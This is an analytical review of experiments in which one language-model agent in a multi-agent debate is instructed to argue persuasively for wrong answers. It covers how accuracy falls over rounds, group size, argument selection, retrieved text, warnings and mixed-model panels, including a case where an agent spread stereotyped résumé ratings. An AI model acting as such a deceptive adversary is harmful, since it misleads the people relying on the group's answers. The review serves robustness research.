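With 100 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points, so another random set of questions could easily give a score 10 points higher or lower. Running the same questions five times averages out the randomness in the models' responses, but the questions themselves might still be unusually easy or hard. Treating the runs as 500 separate questions would shrink the standard error to 2.2 points and make the results look more certain than they are. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes statistical methods for quantifying this kind of uncertainty. The detailed tables of the 2024 experiment give averages without error margins.

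Changes within a debate are more reliable than single scores because both votes concern the same questions. GPT-3.5's loss of 29.6 points on MMLU is more than three standard errors from zero, even assuming the most answer changes in both directions that the scores allow. Yi's loss of 8.6 points on MMLU could be chance if taken alone, but the other results for the four weaker models, sixteen in all with this one, are also losses. The average losses for Qwen and Yi, 13.4 and 11.2 points, are too close to rank the two models confidently.

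The GPT-4o results are even less certain. Every MMLU accuracy score for its individual agents and its votes is a whole percentage, which suggests a single run of 100 questions, since averages over five runs would be unlikely to all be whole numbers. If so, the 6-point loss is a net loss of six questions. If the vote went from right to wrong on six questions and from wrong to right on none, chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 3% of the time. If the counts were ten and four, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time.

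The GPT-4o scores on MedMCQA and Scalr don't fit the stated design either. An honest agent's 75.7% on MedMCQA would mean 378.5 correct answers out of 500. The number of answers used to calculate those scores is therefore unknown, and the changes of 5 to 9 points on these two datasets need the same caution.

### One model in every role

In these experiments, the adversary was always a copy of the model it was trying to persuade. A large drop in accuracy could therefore mean that the model argues well, gives in easily, or both. For example, a GPT-3.5 adversary might have failed to persuade GPT-4o, and a GPT-4o adversary might have persuaded GPT-3.5. Testing every adversary against every group of defenders would separate persuasiveness from susceptibility to persuasion. Nilayam and colleagues later did part of this by using adversaries from the defenders' own model family and from others.

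The comparison is also limited to models available in early 2024, all five of which have since been replaced by newer ones. Amayuelas and colleagues acknowledge that their three downloadable models were not the strongest available even then; they chose them because larger models needed more computing power and ran more slowly. The difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o suggests that losses of 20 to 30 points were not inevitable even in 2024, but two models from one company are too few to show that newer models generally resist adversarial debaters better.

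## More rounds, more agents, better arguments and warnings in the 2024 experiment

In their main experiment, Amayuelas and colleagues had three agents debate for two revision rounds. They then used TruthfulQA to test longer debates, other group sizes, better arguments for the adversary and a warning to the honest agents. They give numbers only for the better arguments. They show the other results in charts and describe only the direction of those effects in the text.

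### Up to nine rounds

Accuracy was still falling when the main debates ended. With more rounds, the honest agents might have recognized that the adversary's argument was wrong, or more of them might have accepted it.

Amayuelas and colleagues let three agents debate for up to nine rounds, counting the initial answers as the first. Accuracy did not recover in the later rounds. They report that honest agents that had switched to the wrong answer did not switch back, and that more rounds often made the group less robust. They also mention that three rounds was the best number for their experiments by the elbow method, which is based on where a curve starts to flatten. So most of the loss probably comes in the first two revision rounds.

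The chart for this test tracks only the group's vote, so it can miss some recoveries. If both honest agents have switched to the adversary's answer and one returns to the correct answer, the vote is still two to one for the wrong answer. A flat line could also mean that groups lost some questions and regained an equal number. The chart can therefore show that groups didn't recover on balance, but it can't rule out that some agents changed back.

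The lasting damage is unsurprising because the adversary never gives up its answer, and once one honest agent has switched, the other faces a majority against it.

### Longer debates without an adversary

Amayuelas and colleagues do not describe a nine-round series without an adversary for comparison, but two studies from 2026 varied the number of rounds in debates among honest agents.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, compared several debate methods on 13 sets of questions. To test the effect of more rounds, they ran debates with Llama 3.1 8B on MATH and with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MathVista, a set of math questions with images. Accuracy fluctuated or leveled off as they added rounds, and on MATH it declined slightly after the first few. These values, too, appear only in a chart.

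In 65 of 100 failed debates examined by hand, the agents had reinforced each other's wrong assumptions. In another 17, the correct answer had come up but was not selected at the end. The other 18 included debates in which a correct agent gave in to a wrong consensus and debates that deteriorated through repetition or formatting errors. Of these failures, giving in to a wrong consensus most resembles a successful attack, and it accounted for at most 18 of the 100.

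One method in the benchmark comes closer to using an adversary. It tells one of two agents to play devil's advocate against the other, but doesn't assign it a wrong answer. For each of the five models tested, this method's average score on the seven text-only datasets was 1.7 to 12.9 points lower than the same model's score when it answered once, directly. The method differs from ordinary debate in other ways, so the forced disagreement may not explain the whole gap.

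In a legal task, accuracy declined as debates got longer. In *L-MAD*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked agents, each playing a different expert, whether a statement follows from articles of the Japanese Civil Code. Using Qwen3-8B, they tested debates of one to five rounds with two to five agents. The decline, averaged over the group sizes, is visible only in a chart with a fitted trend line, and the three test sets have only 73 to 109 questions each.

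One of their debates shows how this can happen. Article 357 requires a pledgee, a lender who holds a property as security, to pay the property's management costs. The agents had to judge the statement that the pledgee pays these costs unless the contract says otherwise, and the correct answer was yes. All three agents said yes in the first round. In the second, one agent objected that the article contains no exception for contracts. The other two accepted the objection, and all three gave the wrong answer.

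A reader who cannot see the agents' instructions could easily mistake the first objector for an adversary. Nguyen and colleagues attribute such reversals to prompts that tell agents to criticize earlier answers, which encourages doubts even when there is nothing left to correct. They recommend ending the debate as soon as all the agents agree.

A fall in accuracy over rounds therefore doesn't by itself prove that the adversary caused it. In the main experiment, GPT-3.5's rising agreement with the adversary was better evidence of persuasion. The nine-round chart doesn't include agreement, so it can't show whether agreement also rose in the later rounds.

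### Two to six agents

In another test, Amayuelas and colleagues kept the initial answers and two revision rounds but varied the group from two to six agents, always with one adversary. With two agents, accuracy was close to zero. Accuracy rose as they added honest agents, but it still dropped over the rounds "in a similar proportion" at each group size. They conclude that a larger group improves results but does not protect the debate from the adversary.

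The two-agent result also suggests that the adversary's answer won almost every tie. When the honest agent is right and the adversary is wrong, each answer has one vote. Honest copies of GPT-3.5 were right on 55.5% of the TruthfulQA questions at the start, so a random tie-break would give such a pair an initial accuracy of about 28%, but accuracy was near zero. If the same rule applied to groups of three, ties can't explain why their initial votes did better than the formula for independent voters predicts. The remaining explanations are that the honest agents tended to be right on the same questions and that the adversary was occasionally correct.

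Some of the improvement from adding agents would probably have happened without an adversary. Li and colleagues measured the accuracy of ordinary debates with two to six agents, using the same models as in their test of the number of rounds.

| Agents | MATH | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53.4% | 66.6% |
| 3 | 55.8% | 67.8% |
| 4 | 53.4% | 67.2% |
| 5 | 57.0% | 66.4% |
| 6 | 56.6% | 70.2% |

They interpret this as an upward trend, but it is weak. Each score comes from 500 questions and has a standard error of about 2 points, and on MATH four agents did no better than two. Voting may explain most of the gain. Five independent answers from the same model, combined by a vote without debate, scored 56.8% on MATH, about the same as five debating agents. Nguyen and colleagues also found that accuracy rose only modestly with more agents in their legal debates.

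When a group includes an adversary, adding honest agents also helps by making the wrong vote a smaller share of the total. This raises accuracy at the start of a debate, but it doesn't stop honest agents from changing their answers in later rounds.

### Whether larger groups resist persuasion

Because of how the votes add up, the similar drops at every group size don't show that honest agents are as easy to persuade in a large group as in a small one. In the three-agent debates on TruthfulQA, the average accuracy of GPT-3.5's honest agents fell from 55.5% to 28.3%. If it fell by the same amount in a group of five, the agents' answers were independent and the adversary was always wrong, the votes would change as follows.

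| Voters, including one adversary | Initial vote | Final vote | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30.8% | 8.0% | 22.8 |
| 5 | 39.9% | 7.1% | 32.8 |

The larger group starts with higher accuracy but finishes slightly lower, because extra voters make a wrong majority more likely once most honest agents are wrong. If groups of three and five lost about the same number of points, the honest agents in the larger group must have kept their correct answers somewhat more often than in this calculation.

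Copies of one model are not independent, which weakens the argument. If the honest agents always gave identical answers, the vote's accuracy would fall by 27.2 points at either group size. "In a similar proportion" could also mean that each group lost a similar fraction of its starting accuracy, in which case larger groups lost more points. Deciding between the two readings would require checking the chart.

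Zhang, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *When Allies Turn Foes*, measured resistance to persuasion more directly. They combined one or two adversaries with one to five honest agents, on 100 questions drawn from MMLU, MedMCQA and a test of everyday knowledge called CommonsenseQA. Their System Defense Index leaves out honest agents whose first answer already matches the adversary's. For the rest, it multiplies two numbers:

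- the share of their answers, over all rounds, that differ from the adversary's
- the average round in which they first give the adversary's answer, divided by the number of rounds plus one.

An agent that never gives the adversary's answer counts as adopting it one round after the debate ends, so its index is 1. In a three-round debate, an agent that adopts the adversary's answer in round two and keeps it has an index of 1/3 × 2/4, or about 0.17.

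The index tracks individual answers, not the group's vote, so diluting the adversary's vote can't raise it. It rose with the number of honest agents for all four models tested (GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and QwQ-32B), though not at every step. A second adversary lowered it and made honest agents give in earlier. This is evidence that extra honest agents reduce persuasion, and against the stronger claim that persuasion works equally well at any group size.

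Agreement among the honest agents may be part of the reason. In another test with GPT-3.5, Zhang and colleagues kept the adversary out of the debate until the honest agents had reached a consensus, and those agents then resisted the adversary better. But the index doesn't measure accuracy, since an agent that switches from the correct answer to a wrong one still counts as resisting if the adversary was arguing for a different answer.

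Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026), in *When collaboration fails*, agree with the 2024 conclusion that adding agents or rounds doesn't reliably reduce an adversary's influence. An uneven rise in resistance is consistent with that conclusion. The evidence suggests that adding honest agents offers limited protection. Having more of them raises the group's starting accuracy and probably makes each agent somewhat harder to persuade, but accuracy still falls during the debate.

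### Better arguments for the adversary

Using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, Amayuelas and colleagues tried to strengthen the adversary in two ways. In one, the adversary wrote several responses each round and a judge model selected the most persuasive. In the other, the adversary received background text from web pages related to the question, which the researchers expected to make its arguments more convincing. The table gives the changes between the initial and final answers in percentage points.

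| Model | Adversary | Change in system accuracy | Change in adversary agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Original | +2.6 | −10.4 |
| GPT-4o | Selected arguments | −5.0 | −9.2 |
| GPT-4o | Background text | +0.5 | +2.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | Original | −25.6 | +40.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | Selected arguments | −32.4 | +30.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Background text | −23.3 | +39.0 |

Selecting arguments made the change in accuracy during the debate worse by 7.6 points for GPT-4o and 6.8 points for GPT-3.5. For GPT-4o, this turned a small gain into a loss. Both shifts are modest for a sample of 100 questions. The table also omits starting and final accuracy, so a larger loss could partly reflect a higher starting accuracy.

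The agreement scores don't confirm that the selected arguments were more persuasive. GPT-4o's agreement with the adversary still fell by 9.2 points, which doesn't indicate a working attack by the researchers' criterion. With GPT-3.5, the accuracy of the vote fell more than before, but the rise in agreement was 10.1 points smaller.

There are at least two possible reasons for the GPT-3.5 result. The selected arguments may have pushed some honest agents towards wrong options that the adversary wasn't defending. Or the adversary may have obeyed its instructions more often. In the original debates, it ended up giving the correct answer to 11% of the questions, so up to 11 points of the 40.1-point rise could have been agreement on correct answers. A more obedient adversary would lose that agreement even if it misled just as many agents. The published changes aren't enough to tell which explanation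 is right.

Background text had smaller and mixed effects on accuracy. GPT-3.5 lost 2.3 points less than in the original debates, and GPT-4o gained 2.1 points less. But GPT-4o's agreement with the adversary rose by 2.5 points, whereas it had fallen by 10.4 in the original debates. Since accuracy hardly moved, some of this increase may be agreement on correct answers. Text about the subject of a question can contain the truth, which may make it harder for a model to defend a falsehood.

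Kraidia and colleagues found that both argument selection and retrieved text could strengthen an attack by making flawed arguments seem more credible, even when the retrieved text was of low quality. The 2024 results give stronger evidence for an effect from selected arguments than from background text, although that evidence comes only from accuracy. Neither method changes the model itself, whereas later researchers trained models to persuade.

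### A warning to the honest agents

Finally, Amayuelas and colleagues tested a defense on all five models. In each revision round, they added a sentence to the honest agents' prompt warning that some agents might be trying to confuse them and lead them to the wrong answer. The warning generally raised accuracy and lowered agreement with the adversary, but not for every model. The researchers don't name the exceptions in the text, and they show the sizes of the effects only in a chart. They conclude that such a warning is not enough.

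The warning doesn't identify the adversary. In a group of three, an honest agent reads one honest response and one adversarial response under the same neutral label, and it may discount the wrong one. To tell them apart, it would have to judge the arguments on their merits, which it was already failing to do. The warning might still help by making an agent less likely to abandon its own answer.

Even a warning that stopped the adversary from persuading anyone would not make up for the adversary's own vote. If no honest copy of GPT-3.5 had changed its answer on TruthfulQA, the final vote would have stayed at about its initial accuracy of 47.2%, far above the actual 21.6%. Improving on 47.2% would have required honest agents to correct each other's mistakes, and a general warning may discourage them from accepting those corrections. To measure that effect, researchers would have to give the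 same warning in debates without an adversary, a test that Amayuelas and colleagues do not describe.

Zhang and colleagues had more success with self-reflection, in which agents reconsider their own earlier responses. Self-reflection raised the average defense index across the five group sizes with GPT-3.5 and one adversary. Some agents that had adopted the adversary's answer corrected themselves, while others that had resisted it became more committed to their own answers. But reflection can also make an agent stick to an initial mistake, because an agent that is confident in its answer may stop producing new ideas.

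## Mixed-model panels with an honest or an adversarial peer

In the 2024 experiment, every agent was a copy of the same model. In June 2026, Nilayam and colleagues published experiments that mix models within a debate. Developers mix models hoping that they will make different mistakes and can correct each other. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) recommended mixing as a remedy for the weak gains of ordinary debate. But an agent that accepts corrections from a different model may also accept that model's errors.

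The experiments test two changes to a group of copies of the same model. The first replaces one copy with a model from another family, which acts as either an honest agent or an adversary. The second starts with a group in which one copy is already an adversary and replaces one of the other copies with an honest agent from another family.

### Set-up

Each panel has three agents, which give initial answers and then revise them over four rounds. Nilayam and colleagues count this as five rounds. They set the models' randomness to its minimum and ran every panel three times on the same questions: 262 from MATH-hard, 682 science problems from SciBench, and 1,319 from GSM8K.

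The defenders are the honest agents from the original model. In the largest experiment, they are copies of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, and the added peer is OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which is much stronger on these questions. The Llama agents started at about 44% accuracy on MATH-hard. When gpt-oss-120b debated only copies of itself on the same 262 questions, it started at 80.2% and finished at 80.6%, according to Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) in *Detection Without Correction*.

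### Four outcomes of a revision

In a revision round, an honest agent can keep its answer or change it. Nilayam and colleagues call a change from a wrong answer to the correct one corrective, and any change to a wrong answer harmful. The harmful-revision rate is the share of all changes that are harmful. They calculate it for the first exchange only, because later answers also depend on earlier rounds.

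Among the questions that all honest agents answered correctly at the start of the debate, the flip rate is the share on which at least one of them is wrong at the end.

The following invented example has two honest agents and six questions. Each cell shows an agent's initial answer, its answer after the first exchange and its final answer.

| Question | Correct answer | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
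| 1 | 12 | 12 → 12 → 12 | 12 → 12 → 15 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 → 9 → 9 | 7 → 7 → 7 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 → 20 → 20 | 18 → 20 → 20 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 → 8 → 8 | 6 → 6 → 6 |
| 5 | 30 | 30 → 30 → 30 | 30 → 30 → 30 |
| 6 | 11 | 11 → 11 → 11 | 11 → 11 → 11 |

Three answers change in the first exchange. Agent 2 corrects its answer to question 3, while agent 1 changes a correct answer to a wrong one on question 2 and replaces one wrong answer with another on question 4. Both of agent 1's changes count as harmful, so the harmful-revision rate is 2/3, or 67%. The number of correct answers stays at nine out of twelve because agent 2's correction offsets agent 1's error on question 2.

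Both agents start with the correct answer on questions 1, 2, 5 and 6. On questions 1 and 2, one agent ends up wrong, so the flip rate is 2/4, or 50%. On question 1, that agent switches to the wrong answer after the first exchange, so the switch counts toward the flip rate but not the harmful-revision rate.

### Adding one peer to a panel of Llama agents

The first comparison has three panels: three copies of Llama, two copies of Llama with an honest gpt-oss-120b, and two copies of Llama with an adversarial gpt-oss-120b. The table shows what the Llama agents did in the first exchange. The first three numeric columns are shares of all their answers, and the last is the harmful-revision rate.

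| Panel | Changed answer | Corrective | Harmful | Harmful-revision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama only | 12.3% | 1.3% | 11.0% | 89.1% |
| With honest peer | 42.2% | 27.3% | 14.8% | 35.2% |
| With adversarial peer | 44.2% | 4.4% | 39.8% | 90.0% |

Copies of Llama rarely changed their answers when they debated each other, and the changes they made were mostly for the worse. With gpt-oss-120b in the panel, they changed their answers more than three times as often, whether it was honest or adversarial. They corrected many errors when it was honest. When it was adversarial, they corrected few, and harmful changes were almost four times as common as in the Llama-only panel.

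The harmful-revision rate hides this increase. It rises by only 0.9 points with the adversary, because it was already close to its maximum of 100% and doesn't depend on how many answers change. The defenders' accuracy shows the damage more clearly:

| Panel | Initial | After exchange 1 | After exchange 2 | After exchange 3 | After exchange 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama only | 44.3% | 42.0% | 41.1% | 42.3% | 41.8% |
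| With honest peer | 43.8% | 69.8% | 71.2% | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| With adversarial peer | 43.7% | 34.2% | 24.4% | 21.6% | 21.8% |

Almost all of the honest peer's benefit came in the first exchange. With an adversarial peer, accuracy fell by 9.5 points in the first exchange, 9.8 in the second and 2.8 in the third, and then leveled off. Measuring accuracy only after the first exchange therefore misses more than half of the damage from an adversary.

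These scores also allow an estimate of how many harmful changes replaced a correct answer. With the honest peer, accuracy rose by 26.0 points in the first exchange, nearly as much as the 27.3% of answers that agents corrected. The agents can have abandoned few correct answers, so most of the harmful changes must have been from one wrong answer to another. With the adversary, accuracy fell by 9.5 points even though agents corrected 4.4% of answers, which suggests that they abandoned correct answers in about 14% of cases, or roughly a third of the harmful changes. These estimates are approximate because the revision figures leave out answers that the scoring program couldn't read.

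The mixed-panel scores cover only the two Llama agents. If they included gpt-oss-120b, initial accuracy with the honest peer would have been well above 43.8%. The rise to 71.1% therefore means the Llama agents' answers improved.

### Smaller effects for other models

Nilayam and colleagues repeated the comparison with OpenAI's gpt-4.1 as the defender and gpt-oss-120b as the peer. They also tested a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, adding a 2-billion-parameter Google Gemma model.

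| Defenders and questions | Measure | Defenders only | Honest peer | Adversarial peer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, MATH-hard | Harmful-revision rate | 89.1% | 35.2% | 90.0% |
| | Final accuracy | 41.8% | 71.1% | 21.8% |
| gpt-4.1, MATH-hard | Harmful-revision rate | 73.6% | 58.8% | 75.7% |
| | Final accuracy | 74.8% | 81.4% | 74.5% |
| Llama 1B, GSM8K | Harmful-revision rate | 84.0% | 74.9% | 86.8% |
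| | Final accuracy | 40.1% | 43.7% | 33.2% |

For gpt-4.1, the adversary made almost no difference to final accuracy compared with a panel of three honest copies, whereas an honest peer in its place raised it by 6.6 points. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the adversary lowered accuracy by 6.9 points, about twice as much as the honest peer raised it.

Nilayam and colleagues report that in every setting, an honest peer lowers the harmful-revision rate and an adversary raises it. The evidence for the honest peer's effect is strong, but the evidence for the adversary's is weaker on MATH-hard, where the increases of 0.9 and 2.1 points are smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the same panel. An adversary from Google's Gemini family also had no clear effect on gpt-4.1. Where that adversary committed to a wrong answer, the harmful-revision rate was 72.6%, about the same as with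 no adversary. In 24% of its initial responses, the Gemini adversary kept checking its work until it ran out of space and never gave a final answer.

### When an added peer is worth the risk

Someone who adds a peer to a panel may not know whether the peer is honest. Nilayam and colleagues calculate a break-even probability that the peer is adversarial, above which adding it does more harm than good on average.

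Let q be the probability that the peer is an adversary. For the large Llama model, the expected harmful-revision rate with the peer is (1 − q) × 35.2 + q × 90.0. This is lower than the original 89.1 as long as

q < (89.1 − 35.2)/(90.0 − 35.2) = 53.9/54.8 = 0.984.

By this calculation, the peer is worth adding unless it is more than 98% likely to be hostile. But the harmful-revision rate barely registers the adversary's damage, so the threshold is misleading. The same calculation with final accuracy, rounded to whole points, gives an expected score of (1 − q) × 71 + q × 22. This beats the original 42 as long as

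q < (71 − 42)/(71 − 22) = 29/49 = 0.59.

The honest peer adds 29 points, and the adversary takes away 20. The thresholds for all three settings are as follows.

| Defenders and questions | Break-even by harmful-revision rate | Break-even by final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, MATH-hard | 98% | 59% |
| gpt-4.1, MATH-hard | 88% | 96% |
| Llama 1B, GSM8K | 77% | 34% |

The accuracy threshold for gpt-4.1 is imprecise because it rests on a loss of only 0.3 points. A loss of 2 points would lower it to 77%. The difference between the two measures matters more for the small model, which should accept a peer that is probably hostile if we count harmful revisions, but refuse one with a 40% chance of being hostile if we measure accuracy.

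Even 59% is a high threshold, since few people would knowingly add a model with close to that chance of being compromised. The case for adding gpt-oss-120b to a Llama panel therefore still holds under this measure, but by a smaller margin. Nilayam and colleagues also point out that their formula gives equal weight to losing a correct answer and gaining one. The threshold should be lower for anyone who cares more about the loss.

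Both calculations leave out the added peer's own vote. An honest gpt-oss-120b would usually vote for the correct answer and an adversary for a wrong one. The calculations also apply only when an honest peer raises accuracy. Wynn and colleagues found that an honest but weaker model can lower it, in which case there is no gain to offset the risk that the peer is adversarial.

### A panel that already contains an adversary

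The second comparison starts with a clean panel of three honest copies of one model. In the same-family panel, one of the three copies is adversarial. The mixed panel keeps that adversary but replaces one of the two honest copies with an honest gpt-oss-120b.

| Defenders and questions | Panel | Flip rate | Harmful-revision rate | Honest-agent accuracy after first exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, MATH-hard | Clean | 13.6% | 89.1% | 42.1% |
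| | Same-family adversary | 30.8% | 87.2% | 40.6% |
| | Mixed, with adversary | 6.1% | 43.7% | 76.3% |
| gpt-4.1, MATH-hard | Clean | 8.7% | 73.8% | 75.5% |
| | Same-family adversary | 9.1% | 72.5% | 74.8% |
| | Mixed, with adversary | 5.4% | 55.9% | 80.7% |
| gpt-4.1, SciBench | Clean | 0.4% | 60.9% | 70.3% |
| | Same-family adversary | 7.3% | 64.4% | 69.1% |
| | Mixed, with adversary | 2.6% | 56.4% | 70.2% |

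The adversary more than doubled Llama's flip rate even though the harmful-revision rate fell slightly. An adversary from the same family can therefore also do harm. When all the gpt-4.1 agents started with the correct answer to a SciBench question, they almost always kept it in the clean panel, but with an adversary at least one agent abandoned it on 7.3% of these questions.

An adversarial gpt-oss-120b nevertheless harmed Llama's accuracy more than an adversarial copy of Llama did. After the first exchange, the two honest Llama agents were right on 34.2% of questions when the adversary was gpt-oss-120b and 40.6% when it was Llama. The experiment doesn't show whether gpt-oss-120b did more harm because it was a different model or because it was more capable.

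In all three settings, the mixed panel had a lower flip rate than the same-family panel. Nilayam and colleagues conclude that an honest agent from another family defends a panel that an attacker has already compromised.

### Which agents the mixed panel measures

Unlike the first comparison, the second includes the honest peer in its scores. The honest agents are two defenders in the same-family panel, but one defender and gpt-oss-120b in the mixed panel. The scores could therefore improve because a stronger model has replaced a weaker one, even if the remaining defender is no better protected.

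For Llama, this can't explain the whole improvement. The 76.3% accuracy after the first exchange is the average of the two agents. If gpt-oss-120b was right on about 80% of the questions, as it was when debating its own copies, the Llama agent must have been right on about 72%. Even if gpt-oss-120b had answered every question correctly, the Llama agent would still have been right on 52.6%, compared with 40.6% in the same-family panel.

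The flip rates also put bounds on how often individual Llama agents lost correct answers. In the same-family panel, at least one of two Llama agents lost a correct answer on 30.8% of the qualifying questions. The average rate per agent was therefore at least 15.4%, and higher if both sometimes failed on the same question. In the mixed panel, the remaining Llama agent's rate was at most 6.1%, the flip rate for the whole panel.

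| Defenders and questions | Losses per defender, same-family panel | Losses of the one defender, mixed panel |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, MATH-hard | At least 15.4% | At most 6.1% |
| gpt-4.1, MATH-hard | At least 4.6% | At most 5.4% |
| gpt-4.1, SciBench | At least 3.7% | At most 2.6% |

The honest peer clearly protected Llama. It probably also protected gpt-4.1 somewhat on SciBench, although the gap is small enough for sampling error to matter. On MATH-hard, it may not have protected gpt-4.1 at all, since the ranges overlap. The qualifying questions also differ somewhat between panels, because a question qualifies for the mixed panel only if gpt-oss-120b answered it correctly at the start.

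This objection applies less to the harmful-revision rate. In *Detection Without Correction*, gpt-oss-120b changed its answer in only about 3% of cases when it debated copies of itself on MATH-hard, and 73% of those changes were harmful. If it behaved similarly in the mixed panels, including the model would have done little to lower their harmful-revision rates.

The clean panel also has more honest agents than the panels with an adversary, three instead of two. The third agent gives the clean panel one more chance to lose a correct answer, but all three must start out correct, which is more likely on easier questions. The small difference between gpt-4.1's flip rates of 8.7% and 9.1% therefore can't show whether the adversary made each agent more likely to abandon a correct answer.

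### Why gpt-4.1's total stayed flat

On MATH-hard, gpt-4.1's total number of correct answers barely changed when one copy became an adversary, but the results on individual questions did change. Nilayam and colleagues matched the two honest agents in the same-family panel with two from the clean panel, which gave 1,572 pairs of debate histories over the three runs. The matched agents from each panel finished with 1,173 correct answers. In 78 pairs, only the agent in the clean panel ended with the correct answer, and in another 78, only the agent facing the adversary did.

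They explain this as two effects that cancel out. On some questions, the adversary kept the honest agents from correcting a plausible wrong answer. On others, it kept them from abandoning a correct answer, as the agents in the clean panel did. In 27 of the 156 mismatched pairs, both agents started with the correct answer and only the one facing the adversary abandoned it late in the debate. In another 28, only the agent in the clean panel did.

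Chance could produce the same symmetry, because the mismatches would also split about evenly if the adversary had no effect and answers varied from run to run. A model can give different answers to the same question even when its randomness is set to the minimum. When Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o graduate-level science questions three times under identical conditions, 22.4% of the pairs of answers to the same question disagreed. The mismatch here is only 10%, though on different questions and with a different model. Comparing two runs of the clean panel would show how much mismatch to expect without an adversary.

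The scoring program may add to the apparent changes. *Detection Without Correction* uses the same kind of automatic comparison and reports that it treats 12π and 37.7 as different answers. A more lenient comparison raised final accuracy on MATH-hard by 2.7 to 6.7 points in the debates and self-correction tests that the paper rescored. Nilayam and colleagues describe a pattern in which the clean panel changed an exact answer to a nearby wrong number. Some of those numbers may have been correct answers in decimal form.

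### Four versions of the attack

Nilayam and colleagues used the same gpt-4.1 panel to test whether better arguments make the adversary more effective. They tried four versions on 100 MATH-hard questions each.

| What the adversary gives | Flip rate | Harmful-revision rate |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer alone | 7.5% | 75.0% |
| A confident assertion without reasons | 5.4% | 83.9% |
| Brief, plausible reasons | 5.8% | 68.6% |
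| A long, invented derivation | 10.0% | 67.6% |

Neither rate rises or falls steadily as the argument becomes more elaborate. The researchers conclude that having a peer committed to a wrong answer matters more than how good its reasons are.

However, this is a poor setting for the test because the adversary had no measurable effect on gpt-4.1's totals in the main experiment, which left little effect for a better argument to increase. The samples are also small. If both honest agents started correct on about 70 of the 100 questions, the lowest and highest flip rates correspond to four and seven questions. It would be more informative to try the four versions on the large Llama model, which lost many correct answers to an adversary. Hao and colleagues found that a plausible argument did make a wrong answer more persuasive in their experiment.

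On math problems, a more elaborate argument may even backfire, because a long derivation of a wrong answer gives a capable model more chances to find the mistake.

### A different model or a stronger one

The honest gpt-oss-120b might help because it makes different mistakes from the defenders or because it makes fewer. Fewer mistakes alone could explain the gain for the large Llama model. The Llama agents' accuracy rose from 44% to 71%, which is still below the 80% that gpt-oss-120b reached without them, so they could have improved this much by adopting its answers most of the time.

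In the gpt-4.1 result, the two defenders finished at 81.4%, slightly above the 80.6% that gpt-oss-120b reached when debating its own copies. A mixed panel could do better than either model debating itself if each model sometimes corrects the other. But with 262 questions, a gap of less than one point is well within sampling error.

Most studies without adversaries find that a panel gains more from capable models than from different ones. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 80 three-model teams drawn from small and medium-sized open-weight models and found that accuracy depended on how capable the members were, not on how much they differed. The teams' debates also scored 1.04 points lower than a vote among nine independent answers from the same models. Li and colleagues found that most mixed panels scored between the worst and best single-model panels.

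Mixed teams were, however, better at overturning a wrong initial majority, doing so in 63.7% of cases compared with 42.9% for teams of copies. This could help a panel that contains an adversary, because the adversary can create a wrong majority by persuading an honest agent. But Ferreira and colleagues measured the effect among honest agents, which, unlike an adversary, can be talked out of a mistake.

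Two tests could separate the effect of a peer's strength from the effect of model diversity. One would add an honest peer that is from another family but no more accurate than the defenders, and the other would add a stronger model from the defenders' own family. Nilayam and colleagues ran neither test, so their results are better evidence for adding a strong honest model than for diversity itself.

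### Diversity as exposure and protection

How susceptible a mixed panel is to persuasion depends on which models are in it. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) paired models for a single exchange on three tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a sentence is sarcastic. Whenever the two disagreed, one read the other's answer and explanation and then answered again. The researchers repeated each step ten times and measured how far the answer probabilities of the model that answered again shifted towards the other's answer.

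Llama-3.3-70B was 13 to 27% more susceptible to influence from peers of other families than from a copy of itself, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was 17 to 79% less susceptible. Overall, the size of the shift depended more on the model being influenced than on the one influencing it. Answering consistently did not protect a model from influence. On the sarcasm task, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model gave the same answer in all ten repetitions for 99.95% of the sentences, yet it was among the easiest to sway.

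This fits the difference between the defenders in the MATH-hard debates. The Llama agents changed 12.3% of their answers among themselves and more than 40% when gpt-oss-120b joined, whether it was honest or adversarial. The gpt-4.1 agents changed 17.9% among themselves and 18 to 21% with gpt-oss-120b. The peer could therefore help or harm the Llama agents more, depending on whether it was honest. Laustsen and colleagues didn't use adversaries or measure whether the changes improved the answers, so their results are about exposure to influence in general.

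Mixing models may protect a panel less when the task has no objectively correct answer. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), four agents rated how well résumés fitted a job, on a scale from 1 to 5, while reading each other's assessments. Each résumé came in 40 versions that differed only in the gender and ethnicity they suggested. For two rounds, the researchers instructed one agent to push its ratings towards stereotypes. The other agents picked up the bias and kept it after the researchers removed the instructions. The bias also spread when all four agents were different models, whichever one received the instructions.

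An honest peer can persuade the other agents on a math problem because they can check its solution against the adversary's, which they can't do when rating a résumé. Even on checkable questions, the honest peer may share the mistake that the adversary defends, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that models' errors overlap. The altered numbers in the MATH-hard experiment would rarely match a mistake the honest peer shared, so the protection that Llama received there may be close to the best case.

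## Five-agent debates with one to three compromised members

In most of the debates described so far, honest agents outnumbered the adversary. In *MADBench*, published in September 2026, Liu and colleagues compromised one, two or three members of a five-agent debate, leaving honest agents in the minority in the last case.

### How the debates work

Each debate has five agents and an orchestrator, another language model that runs the debate and decides its outcome. GPT-4o fills all six roles in the main tests. In one comparison, OpenAI's later models GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra replace it.

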